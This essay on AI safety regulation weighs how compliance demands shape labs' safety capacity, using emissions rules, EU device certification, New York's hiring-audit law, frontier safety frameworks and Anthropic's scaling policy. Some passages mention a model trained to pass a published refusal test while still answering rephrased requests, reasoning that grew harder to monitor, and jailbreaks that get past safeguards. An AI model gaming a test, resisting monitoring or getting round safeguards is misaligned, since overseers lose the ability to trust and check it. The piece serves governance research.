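A small model shows how reporting and building compete for time. The numbers are invented. A lab has S staff-weeks of safety work available each quarter. It spends R of them on reporting and the rest on building capacity. To meet a demand in substance, and not just on paper, it must do another 240 staff-weeks of building. Let a be the share of reporting work that also builds capacity, for example because a report requires test code that the lab can use again. The number of quarters the lab needs is

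T = 240 / (S − R + aR)

| Case | S | R | a | Building per quarter | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Reporting doubles | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| The lab hires | 160 | 40 | 0 | 120 | 2 |
| Half of reporting also builds capacity | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 80 | 3 |

Doubling the reporting triples the time it takes to build capacity, because reporting comes first and building gets only what remains. The closer R is to S, the more each additional report lengthens that time.

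If the deadline is two quarters away, the lab at the starting point will have done only half of the building by then, and what it submits will be mostly paperwork. Even if it were excused from all reporting and spent 100 staff-weeks a quarter on building, it would need 2.4 quarters. It can finish the building on time only if it finds more people. If the deadline persuades managers to hire them, it has worked as a forcing function, a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation put people and attention on a task it would otherwise postpone.

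But hiring adds capacity more slowly than the table suggests. Suppose the new staff contribute nothing in their first quarter and take up 20 staff-weeks of their colleagues' time. The lab then builds 40 staff-weeks' worth of capacity in that quarter and 120 in each later one, so it needs about 2.7 quarters to finish. It did what the legislators hoped, but it misses the two-quarter deadline and would have met a three-quarter one.

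The share of reporting work that also builds capacity, a, matters most when reporting is heavy. If a is one half, the lab with R = 80 needs four quarters instead of twelve. This share is probably higher when outsiders demand results that a lab can get only by running tests than when they demand a description of its approach. Nobody has measured a for a real lab.

### Car exhausts and the 1975 deadline

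In 1970, the United States set carmakers a deadline without knowing whether they could meet it, an approach economists call technology-forcing. The Clean Air Act amendments of that year required them to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give the resulting limits as 0.41, 3.4 and 0.4 grams per mile. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade association for makers of emission controls, lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist.

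Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that Congress let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. To decide, the agency had to assess the technology itself, so the deadline forced the regulator to learn as well. The EPA held a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975.

The EPA at first refused to suspend the 1975 standards. International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler challenged the refusal in court, and the court sent the matter back to the agency (Judge Leventhal's opinion, *International Harvester Company v. Ruckelshaus*). On 11 April 1973 the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, suspended the standards for a year and set weaker interim ones. *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973) called this a compromise that all parties promptly condemned. By March 1975 the agency was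 considering another one-year suspension, this time for 1977 models (Holden, 1975, *Auto Emissions*). In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram per mile.

The law failed to hold carmakers to its original deadlines. They got five extra years for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides and six for carbon monoxide, but they also began fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust chemically, to most new cars in the 1975 model year. MECA reports that the industry met the interim standards. Lee and colleagues use patents to measure innovation between 1970 and 1998, and report that their earlier work found that the regulation drove innovation in emission control. Patents are an imperfect measure of capacity, but a better one than compliance reports. Nobody can say how much of this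 would have happened without the law, because there was no comparable American car industry outside it.

It is also unclear how much of the delay was necessary. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader pointed out in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…* that two small Japanese companies, Honda and Toyo Kogyo, had already met the 1975 standards in EPA tests. Both made much smaller cars than Detroit, so their success doesn't prove that General Motors could have met the standards on time. But it does show why a regulator shouldn't rely only on the largest companies' account of what is possible.

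The short deadline may have narrowed the search for solutions. Time magazine reported that engineers had put nearly all their hopes on the converter, which removes carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Honda met the limits with a redesigned engine instead. The converter also depended on oil companies to supply unleaded petrol, because leaded petrol ruins it. Early converters did little about nitrogen oxides, and the limit on those was the one Congress both postponed and weakened. The same law's deadline therefore worked better for the pollutants that engineers already had a good idea how to remove.

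Airbags are a useful comparison because the same companies faced a technology-forcing safety rule in the same years. Regulators ordered automatic crash protection for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later, and the programme then moved in "fits and starts", according to Lee and colleagues. Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that how agencies implement such rules strongly affects the resulting technology. In earlier work, as Lee and colleagues summarise it, Gerard and Lave held that the EPA's deadlines were more credible because the agency needed Congress to grant delays, whereas the safety regulator could postpone its own. Lee and colleagues object that this leaves out the difficulty of the technology. Both explanations may be right, and the data from two rules can't separate them. If credibility did matter, companies learn to plan for extensions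 when a regulator grants them too easily.

### Medical devices and the shortage of checkers

The EU's Medical Device Regulation had a longer timetable and ran into a different problem. The EU adopted it in April 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. The new rules were due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed them to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old rules could stay on the market until May 2024 at the latest.

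Most devices that pose more than a minimal risk need a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has approved to check devices. They had to qualify again under the new law before they could certify anything, and by January 2023 only 36 had done so. The European Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024, but the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then.

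Hospitals risked losing medical devices that nobody had found to be unsafe. In March 2023 the EU extended the certification deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones. To qualify for the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for certification by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September.

The checkers were not the only cause. The Commission also said that many manufacturers were poorly prepared, and the pandemic disrupted inspections. But even a manufacturer that had built the capacity the law was meant to produce could be stuck in a queue, unable to get the document to prove it. Extending the deadline for everyone also rewarded competitors that had put off preparing.

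Carmakers had to meet a limit in grams per mile that a laboratory could measure, while device manufacturers had to persuade a reviewer that their clinical evidence was good enough, for products ranging from contact lenses to pacemakers. By 1973, carmakers had found a promising way to comply. For medical devices, the way to comply differed from product to product, and manufacturers of older devices often had to collect clinical data they had never needed before. There were also few carmakers, and the EPA could test their cars itself, while thousands of device manufacturers depended on a few dozen notified bodies. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but the figures on certificates suggest that the shortage of reviewers mattered.

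AI evaluation looks more like the medical device case. There is no unit for how much a model helps someone make a weapon, the methods are still changing, and few outside organisations can examine a frontier model properly. The EU AI Act gives labs a year between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement, which is short compared with the transitions that carmakers and device manufacturers needed. But the Act covers only a handful of frontier labs, and they are richer than most device manufacturers.

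### Frequent releases and testing time

Release schedules put time pressure on labs, as do legal deadlines. Reports accompany models, so a lab that releases models more often has to write more reports. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to hold back its Mythos model. Only about two months later, on 9 June, it published its card for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Frequent releases could delay building work, as the worked example shows. Suppose each release takes 40 staff-weeks of reporting. A lab with 100 staff-weeks a quarter and one release a quarter needs four quarters to finish its building work. If it releases a model every two months, reporting takes 60 staff-weeks a quarter and the building work takes six quarters. By then the lab will have released nine models without the capacity the demand was supposed to produce. A real lab would reuse text and test code from one report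 to the next, so each report should take less staff time with practice.

Evaluations also become less useful over time. Dierickx and Cool note that research know-how loses value as technology advances, and in AI this can happen within months. Google's Deep Think update, for example, raised the Gemini 3 models' score on one reasoning benchmark from under a third to over four-fifths in about three months. Once scores are that high, a benchmark will soon stop distinguishing between stronger models. The same happens to tests of dangerous abilities, so the lab has to write harder ones. If replacing old tests takes 20 staff-weeks a quarter, the lab with a release every two months needs twelve quarters instead of six.

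Some evidence suggests that labs have responded by testing for less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months in the past. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

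Its answer could be true. A lab with good test software can do in a day what once took a month, and a shorter testing period would then be a sign of capacity. But automation speeds up question sets much more than it speeds up trials with people or the open-ended search for unexpected abilities. The GPT-4 tester's discovery seems to have come from that kind of search.

Late documents are easier to observe than short tests:

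- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company had described the release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

A late model card is weak evidence of poor testing. The lab may have finished its tests on time but not the write-up, especially if it cares more about its evaluations than its documents. A card published on release day can also describe a week of hurried work. But lateness matters to users, who start relying on a model before they can read about its faults. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the lab finished a test before the release or ran it afterwards to fill a gap.

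When Google updated Deep Think, it was unclear whether the company had tested the new version at all. Labs now update models so often that they must repeatedly decide whether a change is large enough to need new tests, and a team short of time has a reason to decide that it isn't.

Labs create much of this pressure themselves. No law obliges a lab to release a model every two months, whereas a carmaker could not easily skip the 1975 model year. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos shows that a lab can delay a general release when it judges the risk serious enough. In the worked example, releasing a model every quarter instead of every two months would save 20 staff-weeks a quarter, the same gain as hiring more people but without having to train them.

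## How specificity matters: vague commitments and exact rules

The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments led to limits on how many grams of each pollutant a car could emit per mile, and carmakers' engineers could choose how to meet them. The 2023 White House pledge was much less specific. For example, the companies that signed it committed "generally" to protecting children, but the White House did not explain what that involved or how to tell whether a company had done it.

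A demand can be exact about its goal, the means of reaching it, or the evidence that will count as meeting it. These kinds of exactness have different effects inside a lab, as different versions of a demand to protect model weights can show. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Governments often ask labs to protect them because anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

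| What the demand states exactly | Possible wording | How a lab could still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep model weights appropriately secure. | It describes its present security and changes nothing. |
| The goal | A criminal group with $10 million and a year to spend must not be able to copy the weights. | It declares success, and nobody tests the claim. |
| The means | Encrypt the weights, keep the keys in dedicated hardware, and give access to at most 30 named people. | It does all this and leaves open a route that isn't on the list. |
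| The evidence | Each year, attackers whom the government has approved spend three months trying to copy the weights, and the government receives their full report. | It prepares for the attackers' usual methods and neglects others. |

A lab's lawyers could answer the vague version in an afternoon. If the rule specified exact means, the IT staff would buy hardware and shorten the access list. That would protect the lab, but once they finished the last item they would have no reason to keep looking for weaknesses. A rule that specified exact evidence would probably build the most capacity, because a lab that expects skilled attackers every year needs people who can anticipate them and fix the weaknesses they find. This version is also the most expensive, and good attackers might be as scarce as notified bodies were for medical devices.

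The White House text lists security measures but describes them loosely, and it doesn't mention evidence of compliance. Companies should restrict access to the model weights to staff who need it for their jobs, run a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

### How employers gave a vague law its meaning

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work on grounds of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a summary of Edelman's 1992 article.

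Many employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaints procedures. A judge or a job applicant could see these more easily than they could see who was getting promoted. Compliance is symbolic when an organisation adopts visible structures that signal obedience but leaves its practice largely the same.

Personnel managers and lawyers then spread the same structures from firm to firm as a sign of a careful employer. Judges, who had no clear definition either, came to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking how well they worked. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

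Krawiec (2019), in *Let's Talk*, applies Edelman's book to financial regulation and identifies three conditions that contribute to the problem: an ambiguous law, the lack of a clear outcome measure, and intermediaries such as lawyers, who tell firms what compliance looks like. Banks have long been able to shape a law by lobbying before it passes, and Edelman's work suggests they can also shape it afterwards by how they interpret it.

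AI safety meets all three conditions. The pledges use vague words like "appropriate" and "robust" throughout, nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented, and law firms, consultancies and industry bodies already advise labs on what a good safety document contains. The law has also begun to incorporate industry practice. A few labs wrote safety frameworks first, and legislators in California and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice then built their requirements around such frameworks.

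If the careful labs' habits are good, writing them into law helps by obliging careless labs to adopt them. The danger is that a practice becomes the legal standard because it is common, before anyone has found out whether it works. Symbolic compliance can also happen in good faith. An employer unsure of the law may sincerely copy other employers, and a compliance officer hired for show may turn out to be stubborn and good at the job.

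### What sixteen companies did with the White House pledge

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to make the pledge more exact before they could score companies on it. They split its eight commitments into 30 passages, quoted word for word, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. A company earned the point if it had published enough to show that it had done what the passage described.

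Two researchers independently made the same 480 judgements, 30 for each of the 16 signatories, and disagreed on 117 of them, almost a quarter. Wang and colleagues attributed much of this disagreement to ambiguous wording, along with differences in how much detail companies publish. That two people on the same project read the pledge so differently suggests that the signatories' legal departments also had a lot of room to interpret it.

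The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13%. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Of the 30 questions, the one that comes closest to measuring capacity is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required evidence that such a team existed and had adequate resources or authority.

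These scores measure public disclosure up to 31 December 2024. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had released, not journalism or leaks. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company did not disclose work it was doing.

This matters most for model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (One of the paper's charts gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%, but its summary counts Palantir among the zeros.) Labs have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves, some signatories barely develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three questions on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm.

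High scores need to be interpreted as carefully as low ones. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because half of them made no such models and earned the points automatically. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had set no standard for denying credit.

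Some companies filled the gaps with their own interpretations, which is how Edelman's process starts. Meta claimed to have met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models that anyone could read. Salesforce cited a program that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, but they are academics with no say over what the pledge means, and the White House had appointed nobody to decide.

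The high scores also do not show that the pledge changed much. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September, although both groups had at least 15 months to publish something before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect differences that the pledge did not cause.

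They advise future drafters to state a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show a company had met it, without prescribing the means. They also want commitments fitted to each company's place in the industry, and suggest that each company report six months after signing on what it did and whether it acted differently because of the pledge.

### What twelve safety frameworks commit labs to

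At Seoul in 2024, governments asked AI companies for safety frameworks but left most of the contents to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider", so the scores partly measure how specific the frameworks are.

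Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median | With every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, advises and audits) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (security and safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
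| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A lab can hardly argue that a commitment is too difficult to write down when a competitor has already published it. The 54% figure therefore suggests that many low scores result from choice. It is weaker evidence that a lab could keep all these commitments, or that they would work together in one company. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as leading the field. Those companies may find it easier to make bold promises because they are less likely to build a model that would test those promises. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored third highest, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

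The four parts don't all suit exact rules with short deadlines. Risk committees, risk officers and internal audits have a long history in banking and nuclear power, yet only G42 describes a proper management committee for AI risk, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. A legislator could reasonably require these in exact terms and soon. In risk analysis, however, no company scores as much as 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. If they don't, an exact rule with a short deadline would produce numbers that nobody could justify.

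Frameworks also tend to describe safety measures more exactly than the evidence that those measures are sufficient. For security, for example, Amazon spends nearly three pages on its measures, down to the encryption standard, and scores 74% for them. xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scores zero. But for proof that the measures are strong enough for the danger, Amazon scores only 50%, and eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less.

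Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score commitments rather than practice. A company can score well by committing to thresholds that are far too high to catch anything. In their assessment, Meta, which had made firmer promises on paper, scored 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

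A company may also later want to withdraw an exact promise. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed it to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances and to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may notify" law enforcement, and it had dropped its commitment to outside testing. The Midas Project dismissed the draft as mostly placeholders, but Stelling and colleagues report that it contained specific capability thresholds and that xAI removed these too. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The sequence looks bad, although xAI may have concluded that its thresholds were poor, and it published no explanation that would settle the matter.

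### Meeting the letter of a measure

A vague commitment lets a company decide what counts as compliance. If the rule is exact, the company may still meet its letter and miss its purpose, which people in AI call Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 2015, for example, American authorities accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Volkswagen got round the limit for years, even though the limit was exact and the agency had a laboratory that could measure emissions.

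Suppose a regulator publishes 500 dangerous requests and requires every model to refuse 95% of them. A lab can train its model on the list in a few days. The model then passes the test but still answers the same questions when a user rephrases them. This can happen without anyone at the lab intending to cheat, because the engineers have a week to meet the target and their managers will ask how the model does on the list. A secret list that changes every year would be harder to game, but someone has to write it, keep it secret and check that it is still difficult.

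Exact rules can also stay in force after the method they prescribe is outdated. Amazon's framework refers to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption equipment, even though the government had approved its successor in 2019. A company can correct its own policy at any time, but a legislature may need years to amend a law. A law that named a particular virology question set would become outdated much sooner than the encryption standard, and labs would have to keep running the test long after every new model could pass it.

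### New York's audit of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows several of these problems. It came into force in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool.

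The city's rules specify the calculation. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them, the auditor works out an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives a simple example. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that finds a ratio of 0.3 has complied once it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws.

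In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. Two employers can buy the same software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Because of this ambiguity, which Wright and colleagues call null compliance, nobody can count the employers that break the law.

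Employers also had a reason to decide the law did not apply to them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and publishing an audit with bad ratios could help someone bring such a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, since employers with worse results could choose not to publish them. Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering results.

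The audits were often poor, even when they followed the rules. If an employer has too little data from real applicants, the law allows the auditor to use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same selection rate however the tool treats real people, so these audits meet the requirement to report a ratio without giving applicants any useful information about the tool.

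Auditors even disagreed about how to apply the formula. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest rate, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1 because auditors differed on which groups to include when they looked for the highest rate.

Missing information was more serious. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants passed, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

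s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower end is the result if every unknown applicant belonged to the group and failed, and the upper end is the result if they all belonged to it and passed. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. The women's rate could be as low as 40/120 or as high as 60/120, so with the men's rate held at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1. Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

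For hiring tools that score applicants instead of passing or failing them, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, warned before the law took effect that this measure could not reliably detect bias, because it ignores most of the distribution. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues had practical knowledge, since they worked at Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

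The law is exact about ratios but leaves much of the audit undefined. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that it doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The auditor also decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement did little to make up for this. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department mostly waited for complaints, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. A Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that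 the department had particular trouble where employers disclosed nothing. The department has since promised improvements, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes it as having more money and staff and becoming more aggressive in general.

The law firm DLA Piper's advice to employers shows how intermediaries work. The firm calls whether a tool falls under the law "highly fact-specific" and recommends that employers have lawyers analyse how much weight each tool's output carries. It also suggests a privileged review of existing audits, meaning one the employer can usually keep confidential. This is sensible advice for a client, but it moves money and attention towards defining the tool and away from whether the tool treats people fairly.

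AI labs have used similar arguments about scope, as OpenAI did to explain why GPT-4.1 had no system card and xAI did when its coding model exceeded its honesty limit. Either argument may be defensible. But even an exact requirement for "frontier" models or "major" releases depends on how those words are defined, and a lab that writes the definitions can choose when the requirement applies.

### Choosing what to be exact about

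Regulators in other industries have faced the same choice for decades. In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished rules by the stage at which they intervene. A regulator can prescribe the equipment or method, which works best when firms are much alike and a good method exists. If it can measure results, it can set a required result and let firms choose the method. If firms vary and results are hard to measure, it can use management-based regulation, which requires each firm to study its own risks, choose controls, write them into a plan and follow it. In food safety, for example, a factory has to identify the points where contamination could get in, set limits at each one and keep records.

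A lab's safety framework is a plan of this kind. The approach suits AI because labs build different systems, the technology changes quickly, and the people who know most about a model's weaknesses work for the lab. Writing a plan also makes the lab think, which a list of approved equipment does not. But management-based regulation is most attractive where outcomes are hard to measure, and the lack of a clear outcome measure is one of Krawiec's three conditions for symbolic compliance. A food inspector can at least swab a work surface for bacteria, but someone reading a safety framework has no equally simple way to check whether the plan is working.

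Requiring exact evidence could provide part of that check while leaving the method to the lab. For a biological risk test, a government might require the lab to state in writing beforehand what result would change its release decision, then report how novices performed with and without the model, which version was tested, and how many attempts were allowed. The lab would still design the tasks, recruit the participants and work out how best to get the model's full performance. It would struggle to produce these results without building some ability to test.

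Local Law 144 is a serious objection to this idea, because it also specified the evidence exactly and left employers fairly free to choose the means. But its ratios are easy to calculate, and an auditor could calculate them from invented data. An employer could also decide that it didn't owe an audit. A demand for evidence has to specify the final number, where the data come from and which systems it covers, and someone outside the company has to be able to recognise a bad answer. Where governments can't meet these conditions, demanding exact evidence may only produce more expensive paperwork.

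Rules that prescribe exact methods are still the better choice for the parts of AI safety that labs can borrow from older industries. Encrypting model weights and limiting who can access them are well-understood precautions that an inspector can check in a day, and a lab with a weak security team is safer following a list than inventing its own approach. Methods for testing dangerous abilities may be out of date within a year, so prescribing them would make good teams spend time on poor tests. A government could also start with general principles and move to exact rules as methods settle.

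This judgement rests on a handful of cases. Nobody has compared similar labs under vague and exact demands, and the companies that publish the most exact commitments differ from the rest in many other ways.

### How to count a refusal

Even a detailed requirement leaves some choices open. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model is unable to help with an attack or only declining to. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable whenever it declined.

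The choice can decide the result. Suppose a model is given 100 hacking tasks, completes 40, fails 35 and refuses 25, and the lab's threshold for extra safeguards is 50%.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% | No |
| Leave them out | 40 / 75 | 53% | Yes |
| Count them as successes | (40 + 25) / 100 | 65% | Yes |

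OpenAI took the cautious option, which risks overstating what the model can do but makes testers less likely to miss a danger. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible and notes that OpenAI partly disclosed it. She objects that the system card presents it like any other detail of method, although it is a decision about which mistake would be worse. A general duty to disclose lets the lab decide whether and how to mention such a choice. A lab that counted refusals as failures could describe its test just as briefly and report a much more reassuring number.

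She gives two more examples. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, with the model's own good behaviour as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Better science would not have settled either decision, because each also depended on how much risk the company was willing to accept or how much outside scrutiny it wanted.

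Martino Lena proposes that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, keep a public list of the points in a model's life where labs have to make such judgements. Each lab would record what it decided at each point and on what principle. The AI Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare them and ask why one lab counts refusals differently from all the others. The list would specify exactly where a lab must explain itself, but leave open how it does so and what standard the explanation must meet.

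That openness is also the proposal's weakness, because a lab could write "in line with industry practice" beside every entry. If enough labs did so, the phrase might become the accepted answer, much as a complaints procedure became evidence of fair employment. The AI Office would need staff who know enough to reject it. For refusals, a simpler remedy is to require labs to report completions, failures and refusals separately, so that readers can work out all three scores. But a regulator can write that rule only after someone has noticed that labs can choose how to count refusals, and a public list would make such choices easier to notice.

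## What one lab's safety thresholds produced: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Labs also set demands for themselves, and the best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first safety framework a lab published, and version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. Under the policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what safeguards such models would need.

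The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points to a clause in version 2 that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

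Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, but the policy put pressure on the company much as an outside demand would. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted the policy to act as a forcing function on its own staff and to encourage similar policies elsewhere. Legislators later required frameworks of this kind, and Anthropic now addresses those requirements in a separate compliance document. Outsiders also treated the policy as a promise and objected when the company changed it.

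Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also gave an unusually detailed account from inside the lab. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, he published his own assessment of what the earlier versions had achieved. He was defending a rewrite he had been pushing for about a year, so his claims need checking against other documents wherever possible.

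### A three-month schedule and a number nobody could measure

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to reassess a model after every three months of improvements. In October 2024 the company extended this interval to six months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because the shorter schedule had made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

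On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits to some lapses in that first year. It completed one round of evaluations three days late. This was a trivial breach, and the testers did better work than they would have by meeting the deadline, because they used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts.

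The first version also required a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models Anthropic had tested and any model that might cross a threshold. Anthropic's testers had no reliable way to predict that buffer, and in one domain they had not designed their evaluations to establish it. The company replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates. Anthropic reported all of this itself, and both changes made compliance easier, but its explanations are specific and plausible.

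### Making jailbreaks harder

Karnofsky's main success story concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject, so someone planning an attack could use it for weeks. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

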